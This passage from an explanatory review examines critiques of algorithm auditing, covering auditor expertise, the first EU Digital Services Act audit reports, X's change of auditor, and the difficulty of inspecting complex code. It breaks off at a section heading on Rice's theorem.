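# Critiques of algorithm auditing: expertise, complexity, timing and the case for acting before deployment

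## What an algorithm audit is and what critics object to

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an automated system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria. These systems rank job applicants, score loan requests, pick tax returns for inspection and recommend videos, using rules that a programmer wrote or that machine learning derived from data. An auditor may check whether a system discriminates by race or sex, works as well as its maker claims, or complies with a particular law. Laws increasingly require such audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms undergo an independent audit every year, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues explain in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results,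 according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

*Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, presents auditing as a way to reduce an imbalance of knowledge. A developer knows more about a system than the company that buys it, and the company knows more than the regulator or the people the system sorts. An audit narrows the gap by having a specialist examine the system and report to those who lack that expertise.

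Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gives a hypothetical example of a typical candidate for an audit in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). An employer receives thousands of applications a month for call-centre jobs. An automated tool collects each applicant's answers to an online questionnaire, adds personal information from commercial data brokers, and selects the top 10 per cent for further review. After several months the employer discovers that the tool disproportionately screens out applicants from racial minorities. Real employers now use AI to screen candidates, monitor staff and decide promotions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026).

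### Two ancestors

People who agree on the core of the definition still disagree about what else the word "audit" implies. A widely used definition, quoted in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), covers only independent assessments that aim at accountability. Hartmann and colleagues keep the aim of accountability but don't require independence, so a company can audit its own product. The term has no settled meaning, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, so a company can put its system through an undemanding check and then advertise the system as audited.

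Some of the vagueness comes from the history of algorithm auditing, which descends in part from the audit study, a field experiment that government economists devised to detect racial discrimination in housing. The experimenter presents a landlord, car dealer or employer with people or documents that differ in only one trait, and compares the responses. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied to about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, varying the name on the CV and using birth records to choose names with racial connotations. According to lecture slides from Penn HCI, applicants with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback. Joanna Lahey later sent out CVs for women aged 35 to 62 in Massachusetts and Florida, and found that younger applicants were 42 to 46 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. Experiments like these don't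 need the employer's cooperation, but they reveal nothing about the employer's reasoning except that the name or age made a difference.

Researchers applied almost the same method to software. They create fake user accounts ("sock puppets"), write programs that send a website thousands of requests, or recruit volunteers who share what a site shows them.

The other ancestor is the professional audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) points out that American statutes from the Securities Act of 1933 to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 require and govern financial audits. In software engineering, an audit is an independent evaluation of whether a product conforms to its standards and specifications. Aerospace firms have audited how components work together since the 1960s. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) list the conditions that such audits meet: an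 external and independent auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would occur, so that a claim about a whole system rests on tests of the whole system. They reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found large gaps between those conditions and what the documents described. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

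These traditions have different standards of success. A CV experiment succeeds if it tests one hypothesis well, while an accountant who examined only one ledger would have failed. Much of the criticism of algorithm audits comes from judging work in one tradition by the standard of the other.

### What auditors examine

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum divides audits into governance, empirical and technical audits, and the call-centre tool could undergo any of them. In a governance audit, the auditor reads the employer's policies and records to find out who approved the tool, whether anyone documented its purpose, and whether the reviewer ever overrules it.

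An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people apply for a job, and the tool passes 72 of the white applicants and 28 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 12 per cent and 7 per cent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 7/12, or about 0.58. This ratio shows a disparity but not its cause. Some item in the brokers' data may be a proxy for race, or the tool may have learned from the ratings of prejudiced supervisors. An audit is called a black-box audit when the auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs.

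In a technical audit, the auditor examines the training data, the code and how the developers built and tested the model. The fullest version requires white-box access, which means access to internals such as the code, the weights (the numbers set during training) and the gradients (which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result).

An audit can also cover how people use the software. The call-centre tool only produces a shortlist, and a person makes the next decision, so the process could be unfair even if the ranking is fair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats the interaction between people and AI as a separate audit target from whether the system performs reliably. Auditors have been slow to adopt this wider scope. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57 per cent of the measures in use for responsible AI concerned the model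 alone and 3 per cent concerned the full system.

### Who audits

In a first-party audit, the developer's own staff examine the algorithm. They have the best access and are well placed to get problems fixed, but their employer seldom publishes their findings. In one exception, the public learned in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

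In a second-party audit, the developer pays a contractor to do the checking. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two from the hiring trade that used largely different methods, although the products were similar. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited a competitor, HireVue, by assessing its documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. Critics objected to how both clients used the audits. In an open letter, researchers objected that pymetrics was marketing a study as a "third-party audit" when it had funded the study and its employees had co-written it. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit's results while keeping the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

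Third-party auditors are independent of the developer and include journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators. The best-known example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The analysis found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. A newspaper that sent matched fictitious applications to the call-centre employer would also be a third-party auditor.

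Authors do not use these labels consistently. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a third-party auditor is someone engaged specifically to do the audit, usually under pre-set standards, and exposés by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also reserves the word "audit" for work with formal access to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired auditor "external" and uses "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired. The in-house category is not clear-cut either, since a company can outsource its internal audit function entirely, an option that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers. A statute that requires a "third-party audit" without defining it could therefore either allow or exclude a paid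 consultant. Proposals that accept a working relationship between auditor and company try to limit that relationship's influence on the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, would require disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and audit roles.

### Before and after deployment

Ex ante means before deployment, and ex post means after it, once a system has made real decisions and their effects can be observed. Audits can be done at either stage. An auditor can run the call-centre tool on old or invented applications before launch and count who got through afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues state that their definition is neutral on timing, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the term "prospective" audits for those done before a release. European law uses both kinds. The AI Act provides for a conformity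 assessment of high-risk systems, in which the maker or an approved outside body shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act examine platforms already in operation.

Writers on the subject nonetheless tend to use "audit" as though it meant only an audit done after deployment. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the charity DataKind UK, places audits after deployment in its summary table, although its text includes the example of a company running a bias audit on a hiring system it is building. Outsiders can rarely get access to a system until it is in use, so most audits that make the news are of live systems. But an argument against waiting for harm to appear does not apply to audits done before launch, and critics who miss this reject more than their argument supports.

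### What an audit is not

A transparency duty requires a company to disclose something, such as its source code or the fact that software ranked the applicants, but does not require anyone to compare the disclosure with a standard. The distinction between transparency and auditing is partly disputed. Kim classes auditing as one way to promote transparency, because audit results reveal a good deal about how a system operates even when the code stays secret.

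An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects, written before the system is used, usually by the organisation that builds or buys it. For the call-centre tool, the assessor would ask who could be harmed if an employer ranks people on brokers' data, and how to reduce that harm. An auditor would ask whether the ranking meets an existing criterion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds that an effective external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it.

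A regulator's investigation typically begins with a suspected breach of the law and uses powers to demand documents, data and code. It may include an audit. When the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago, it found that the rankings favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Unlike a private auditor, who can only report findings, a regulator can take enforcement action.

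### Three objections and an early alternative

Some critics argue that few regulators or audit firms know enough about software, statistics and law to judge an automated system. An audit by people who cannot interpret what they see may give a bad system undeserved credibility.

Other critics argue that complex models are hard to inspect. A system that has learned its rule from data may contain nothing that even an expert can read, so an auditor with full access still could not predict how it will treat the next applicant.

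The remaining objection is that audits find harm only after it has happened. By the time anyone measures the call-centre tool's rejections, the rejected applicants have lost their chance at those jobs, and a correction helps only people who apply later.

The objections call for different remedies. Training and money could in principle address the objection about expertise, but they would not help with a model that nobody can interpret. Even an auditor who understood a system perfectly could examine it too late to prevent harm.

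Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) were early to combine doubts about inspection with a case for acting sooner. In *Accountable Algorithms*, an article by computer scientists and lawyers that appeared in its final form in 2017, they argue that laypeople can't read source code and that even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Machine learning makes prediction harder, because the code then contains only the method of learning. A reader of the call-centre tool's code would see how it learns from records of past employees, but very little about why it ranked one applicant below another. They consider testing from the outside the weakest of the available methods. Publishing the rule would not settle the matter either, since an applicant could still wonder whether the employer had applied it to her.

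They conclude that designers must build accountability in from the start. They argue that an organisation can use techniques from cryptography and software verification to demonstrate procedural regularity, meaning that it applied one announced rule consistently to every decision. They concede that the rule itself may still be a bad one.

Their argument concerns the point when designers finish a system, which comes before deployment. An audit in the week before launch is ex ante, but by their reasoning it is already too late to obtain evidence that the designers didn't plan for the system to provide. They do not want to abolish later review, since the design work is meant to give overseers something reliable to examine.

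Kim wrote her essay as a reply to them. She argues that bias in a hiring tool can come from supervisors who rated past employees unfairly, or from a workplace that hurt some employees' performance by denying them mentors. Careful coding cannot rule out either source, so someone still has to check whom the tool rejects.

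## Do auditors have the expertise?

Critics argue that a sound audit of an algorithm needs technical, legal and domain knowledge, and that many auditors lack at least one of these. They add that clients and the public can't tell a good auditor from a bad one, so an audit report deserves little trust even if everyone involved is honest.

The call-centre tool shows why an audit might need many kinds of knowledge. Anyone with a calculator can work out its impact ratio of 0.58, but a statistician has to find out whether an item in the brokers' data stands in for race, and a lawyer has to say whether the employer may use a tool with that ratio. Someone who knows call centres has to judge whether the tool selects for anything the job requires. One person rarely knows all this, but a team can. The expertise needed also depends on the audit's criterion. An auditor who only has to confirm that the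 employer published the correct ratio doesn't need to understand the model.

The conclusion depends on auditors varying in competence and on readers being unable to tell which ones are competent. If nearly all auditors were competent, readers could trust a report without knowing who wrote it. If competence varied but was easy to see, they could rely on the good auditors. When competence varies and nobody can see it, the market may make things worse, because careful audits cost more and a firm can't charge for care it can't demonstrate to buyers.

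### What the field scan supports

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied the people who audit algorithms for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that did such audits or closely related work, collected 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

Their scan is good evidence that outsiders could not judge an audit's quality. Auditors had no widely used standards, so a company's claim that its product had passed an audit was hard to verify. The pymetrics and HireVue audits, for example, used very different methods. The authors recommended that the law require disclosure of key findings for peer review, and that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited.

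The scan is weaker evidence that auditors lacked skill, because a survey records what auditors say about their work. To measure competence, researchers would have to repeat the audits, or plant a known fault in a system and count how many auditors found it. The scan also describes the field in 2022, before the first audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires platforms to publish their audit reports, so outsiders can now read what paid auditors did for each obligation.

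### Accountants as platform auditors

The DSA's yearly audits cover the online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, which makes these second-party audits, although the law adds rules to protect the auditor's independence. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the main rules: the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, its fee must not depend on the result, and it may not serve the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

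Article 37 also requires auditors to have "proven expertise in the area of risk management, technical competence and capabilities". A more detailed Commission regulation lets several organisations meet this requirement jointly, provided that each is independent. An accounting firm without machine-learning specialists can therefore bring some in.

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audit reports in late 2024. Three of the world's largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to Albert in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. The other auditors all used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. It sets out how to plan, collect evidence and report, but has no criteria for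 what a video recommender should do.

Zornetta questions whether traditional accounting firms knew enough to evaluate how platforms moderate content. Her reading of all 19 audit reports shows that the audits were useful where the work resembled bookkeeping. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those in its public transparency report. Deloitte also found errors in Booking.com's count of the government orders it had received. EY found that Facebook and Instagram had not reported restrictions on users' ability to earn money, though the law required them to. The auditors found these faults in compulsory disclosures by checking figures and documents.

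Other results fit the critics' predictions better. Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on LinkedIn's transparency report because LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems that produced it, and the systems were too complex for Deloitte to design another test. More skilled technicians might have designed one, though the missing records would have hampered any auditor. Few auditors systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. That comparison mainly requires skill with data, so its rarity is some evidence that the audit teams lacked technical knowledge.

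Specialist auditors did not obviously do better than accountants. Holistic AI, a specialist, found Wikipedia compliant with all 77 requirements that applied to it. That finding may be correct, but one clean report can't show that a specialist would find more faults than an accountant.

### Obligations that auditors skipped

The first-round reports have large gaps. Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The European Commission was already investigating the platforms over each of these obligations. They included the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the DSA's term for large-scale harms such as damage to public health, elections or fundamental rights.

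EY said it could not be sure that it knew enough, because the Commission's investigation might produce significant evidence against the platform. It also said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip an obligation for this reason, and argues that audits matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

A lack of skill does not explain these gaps. EY assessed YouTube's compliance with Article 34, which the Commission was not investigating, but gave no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with the same article.

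A better explanation is caution about liability. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, published a position paper advising auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion while the Commission is investigating. Albert infers that the firms fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. This is his interpretation, since the reason the firms give is missing evidence. But FTI gave conclusions on X's obligations while the Commission was investigating them, so it was possible for an auditor to do so.

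### Criteria that came from the platform

An auditor has to decide what a rule means before checking compliance with it. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but it doesn't define "frequently". In its Facebook audit, EY usually copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook management's definition where one was available.

Facebook defined "frequently" as seven or more infringements in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block within a geographical area. It defined "timely" handling of complaints as handling within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in which EY interpreted the law itself or told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

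This approach can miss plain problems. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's and Instagram's versions did not stay switched on. EY did not mention this as a problem, and had not asked whether an option that keeps switching itself off gives the user a real choice. Anyone could have noticed the fault by using the app for a while, so a lack of technical expertise was not the obstacle.

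Unclear legal standards partly explain this. The Commission deliberately left auditors free to choose their methods and did not define how large an error in a transparency report must be to count. According to Zornetta, major audit firms objected during the public consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports hard to compare and could undermine independence.

The regulation also requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty that the platform complies. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, the auditor would only have to state that it had found no sign of a material error. Zornetta notes that the higher standard has rarely been applied to qualitative matters. An auditor that must give this assurance when a key term is undefined has a reason to adopt the platform's own definition.

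Holznagel rejects the view that the regulation is to blame. He argues that auditors have to interpret the law to assess compliance with it, and that they may disagree with one another, as courts of first instance do. FTI partly did this in its audit of X. To assess whether X's terms and conditions were in clear and intelligible language, as the DSA requires, it ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used. Holznagel may be right about what the law requires, but most audit firms will probably stay cautious until the Commission supplies benchmarks or penalises them for using the platform's own.

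### No opinion on the algorithms

Article 37's requirement of technical competence matters most for recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees. A recital to the DSA mentions the ability to audit algorithms. Yet in its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not operate as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, as did Deloitte about LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since the possibility that an algorithm malfunctions is a reason to test it.

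EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender, and it confirmed that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube discloses to the public. Somebody on the team could therefore read at least part of the material. But confirming a list of parameters reveals little about which videos the system promotes, or to whom. EY may have lacked the skill to go further, or it may have had the skill but not wanted to vouch for the result. The Commission's regulation also did not require EY to test the algorithms unless it had "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel thinks that research, press reports and whistleblowers had already given plenty of reasons for doubt.

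Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), a team with legal and computing expertise, examined the technical work more closely in *Beyond the Checkbox*. They compared how auditors had checked three legal requirements that depend on how algorithms behave, using the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. For each platform and requirement, they recorded the method the auditor described, the evidence it cited, the limits it admitted and the conclusion it reached.

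| Requirement | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared the recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the audit period |
| No advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor | Said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that the user had stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's proceedings |
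| No advertising that targets people through sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

None of the checks on advertising would catch a system that had learned to identify people with an illness from their viewing habits. The ratings were also a misleading way to compare platforms, because they partly reflected how candid each platform's auditor was. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received worse ratings where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims unsupported by statistics.

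The results point to more than one cause. EY compared outputs at YouTube but only looked for a menu option at Facebook, so the firm knew of a better test and did not use it everywhere. The missing accuracy figures are a stronger sign of weak technical expertise, because a specialist who had validated a system for sorting minors from adults would normally report how often it was wrong. But the figures might be in the confidential versions of the reports, which the researchers could not see. The researchers also could not check whether auditors did what they described. Their sample covers only two firms and leaves out FTI's more critical audit of X.

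Solarova and colleagues mainly blame the methods that auditors inherited from finance. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor inspects records, watches a procedure, questions staff, seeks confirmation from third parties or repeats a procedure. These techniques suit financial records better than a recommender system that keeps learning from its users. They also leave the auditor dependent on what the platform says about itself, which may be wrong. In earlier research that the paper cites, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations were present would have missed that these were false.

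The researchers propose tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts posing as people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same range of interests, use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor then compares how many advertisements match each group's interests. If the minors' accounts do not get significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

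That conclusion doesn't follow, because a test with too few accounts or too much random variation would also fail to find a significant difference, so a platform that obeyed the law could fail because the audit was too small. The authors concede that such audits are technically demanding, that simulated users don't behave like real ones, and that existing studies are hard to replicate. Computer scientists would bring skills that accountants lack, but they don't yet have a settled method either.

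### How X changed its auditor

FTI's 2024 audit of X was the most critical of the first round on systemic risk, and the only one to conclude that a platform had failed to comply with Articles 34 and 35. FTI found gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. According to Albert, X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

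FTI stood out from its rivals for its willingness to reach a conclusion, but it was not obviously better qualified. FTI Consulting (2024) describes one senior member of the team as an information systems leader and another as a forensic accountant and former auditor. People with those backgrounds would also fit in at EY or KPMG.

This willingness had risks. FTI judged that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data although, as Zornetta notes, the Commission had already reached the opposite view in preliminary findings. The larger firms avoid this kind of embarrassment through their policy of silence.

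X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Albert recounts that X, in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the next audit.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements. BDO gave no opinion on ten that the Commission was investigating, including the duties on which FTI had found against X. On another 14, it examined only the design of X's processes, because X had reported no occasion to use them during the ten-month audit period. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, although it would be surprising if a large social network had no such users in that time.

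The report makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. As far as the law allows, BDO accepted no responsibility for its opinions to anyone except X. The overall opinion was negative only because BDO had not assessed the ten obligations. Otherwise it would have been "positive with comments", as X (2025) repeated in its formal response. BDO made no recommendations.

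The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and there is no proof that X chose BDO because it expected fewer criticisms. Other auditors can still see that the firm that criticised X lost the work. The ten-year limit prevents an auditor from growing too close to a client, but it does not protect an auditor whom the client drops after one unwelcome report.

The case also weakens the assumption, central to the argument about expertise, that clients can't tell auditors apart. X could have read the industry group's position paper and predicted how a member firm would handle the open investigations. But a member of the public who knew only that X had been independently audited two years in a row would not know that the second auditor had left out the first auditor's most serious findings.

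### The second and third rounds

Of the 19 companies and services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. The second round also included four newly audited platforms. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 platforms with a negative overall opinion, one with a positive opinion with comments (Snapchat), and one with a fully positive opinion (the adult site Stripchat). These overall opinions are a poor measure of how well a platform did, because a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the whole opinion negative.

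The results look better when counted by individual obligation. KPMG (2026), itself one of the main DSA auditors, found that positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first and second rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The rest were positive with comments.

The three categories add up to 100 per cent in both years, so the count either omits the obligations on which auditors gave no opinion or puts them in another category. Negative conclusions could have fallen because platforms complied better, or because auditors withheld judgment, as BDO did on obligations that FTI had found X was breaching.

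*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third-round reports published by 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. FTI, now auditing Pornhub, found for the second year running that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument. Its earlier criticism of X was therefore not an isolated case, and Pornhub had kept FTI as its auditor after a bad result.

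Clearer standards may also be helping, because auditors can apply them without any new technical skill. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Under the guidelines, asking users to state their age is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and they interpret the general duty to protect minors, not the ban on profiling them for advertising. Even so, an auditor would now find it harder to accept stated ages without comment, as EY did for Meta in 2024.

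Other parts of auditing are getting harder. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and Roblox and Reddit to its list of very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Auditors who declined to give an opinion on a video recommender will now have to audit a chatbot that writes its own answers.

### Can the expertise be built?

Defenders of audits can reply that algorithm auditing is a young profession and expertise can be taught and certified. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues argue for accrediting auditors and overseeing their work, drawing on other fields that rely on outside inspection. Financial auditing is the obvious model. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies.

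Accreditation would help clients and readers who can't judge an auditor's competence themselves. They would only need to check that the auditor was on a register, and an auditor could lose its place for bad work. Accreditation is still a proposal for DSA audits. Article 37 sets conditions for auditors but creates no body to approve them in advance. Instead, BDO's report on X has an appendix for documents attesting that BDO meets the conditions. The Commission could criticise auditors who skip obligations that are under investigation, but according to Albert it had not formally addressed the practice by the time X changed auditors.

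International standards have got further, though for a narrower kind of audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. These systems are the policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to control its use of AI, so the standard supports what the British regulators call governance audits. A certifier could meet the standard without being able to tell whether the call-centre tool uses a proxy for race.

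The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, takes a more gradual approach. It favours eventually certifying or registering individual professionals, but did not create a register of qualified auditors. As first steps, the government promised to bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, identify the skills auditors need and work out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

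Some AI companies now employ specialist evaluators, so the technical skill exists. Regulators need it too, to recognise poor audit reports when they enforce a law like New York's or decide on licences.

Oversight of a profession can catch misconduct, but it does not guarantee good work. Britain's audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case that Albert notes was unrelated to X or the DSA.

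More training would not have filled the gaps in EY's audit of Facebook or BDO's audit of X. The evidence that the auditors lacked technical skill is strongest where they omitted accuracy figures or failed to compare public datasets. The obligations they skipped and the definitions they borrowed have more to do with liability, unclear law and the platform's choice of its own auditor, none of which a certificate of competence would change.

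Changing how auditors get their work might do more. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. An auditor of algorithms also has less evidence to work with than a pollution auditor, who can put a probe in a chimney.

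The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites evidence for an evaluation of the DSA. Critics could use it to ask for rule changes, so that someone other than the platform chooses the auditor and auditors assess obligations the Commission is investigating instead of skipping them.

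## Can complex algorithms be inspected at all?

One objection to auditing applies even if the call-centre employer hires auditors who know enough about software, statistics, employment law and call centres. To call a tool lawful, auditors have to know how it will treat applicants it has not scored yet. Some systems are so complex that nobody can know this, so a clean audit report on one proves very little.

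Critics use "complex" for several different problems, some much worse than others. An auditor also may not need to predict every decision an algorithm makes to reach a useful conclusion.

### Four things called complexity

An algorithm can be hard to inspect because its code is unreadable, it learns its rules from data, it has many interacting components, or it changes constantly. X's recommender system has all four problems. X published much of the system's code in 2023 and a large update in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) investigated how much an outside auditor could learn from the published code.

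The code runs to about 615,000 lines, so reading it from beginning to end is unrealistic. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline a user sees and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They used AI models to find definitions and follow references between files, and checked the results themselves. Length is the mildest kind of complexity, because every line of a long program has an exact meaning and reading it is getting easier.

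Rules learned from data are harder to inspect. A model called Navi estimates how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or engage with it in 13 other ways, and the program combines the 15 estimates into a score. No programmer wrote the rule Navi uses. An auditor who had the whole model would have a very long list of numbers, none with a plain meaning. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the work of the researcher Jenna Burrell, who separates this problem from deliberate secrecy and from a reader's lack of training. She traces it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and the way people reason.

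*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes not understanding a learned rule from not understanding how the system learned it. The learning process can be sensitive to small differences in its starting conditions. An auditor only has to deal with the current rule to find out whether today's call-centre tool discriminates, but would also have to understand the learning process to know whether next year's retrained version will.

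Interacting components make a system hard to inspect even when each one is simple. X's system consists of dozens of services that exchange data. The published code multiplies the score of a reply from someone the user doesn't follow by 0.75 because it is a reply and by 0.75 again because it comes from a stranger, leaving about 56 per cent of the original. That arithmetic is easy to follow, but whether the user sees the reply also depends on some 1,700 competing posts, several filters, and labels such as "spam" that X's language model, Grok, may have attached.

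Constant change limits how long any finding stays true. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours", but the public code has had only two substantial updates since its first release. It also contains old code that no longer runs. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the current code does not define, all in files left over from 2023. An auditor who didn't check which parts were still in use could have criticised X for something it had stopped doing. In January 2026, before Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared, X separately published a rewritten version of the system.

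However, unpublished material stopped Bekavac and Mayer more often than complexity did. They list 13 dead ends, places where the running code depends on something X did not publish. The missing material includes the ranking models, the instructions given to Grok, and the real values of 30 weights that determine which kinds of engagement the system rewards, all of which are set to zero in the published code. X could supply the weights by handing over a file. It may have good reasons not to, since spammers would also like to see them, but withholding them does not show that the system is impossible to inspect. Even if X handed over everything, Navi and Grok would still be difficult to understand.

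### Reading the code

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. For the call-centre tool, an analyst could list the items of brokers' data it takes in and find every threshold at which its treatment of applicants changes. Sometimes an analyst can prove that a statement about the program is true for every possible input. Kroll and colleagues note that the aviation industry uses such methods to make sure guidance software never crashes.

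Their main example of the method's limits is Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. Experts reviewed the code without finding it, and leading commercial tools designed to find this type of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for. Reviewers are even less likely to notice an unfair hiring rule if nobody has described in advance what it would look like.

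Some of a program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code. Many programs that draw random samples use the time of day as a starting point, so they draw a different sample each time they run. A program may also behave differently when other software installed alongside it is updated. With machine learning, behaviour depends even more on things outside the code, because the decision rule itself is stored there.

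### Running the program

Dynamic testing means running a program and observing what it does. The analyst can watch it handle real cases or, more powerfully, choose the inputs. An auditor of the call-centre tool could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode and see whether the tool ranks them differently.

Such a test shows how the tool treated those pairs, but it can't show for certain how the tool would treat an untested pair, even a very similar one. A program can contain a special case that almost no tester would hit by accident. Kroll and colleagues cite Juniper's NetScreen security devices, where a backdoor went undetected for years although experts had examined the products closely.

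Analysts can learn more by combining code inspection with testing. If the code shows that a hiring tool treats everyone with more than two years' experience identically, a single test covers them all. Learned rules rarely divide applicants into such neat classes, so this shortcut works best on hand-written programs.

### Rice's theorem

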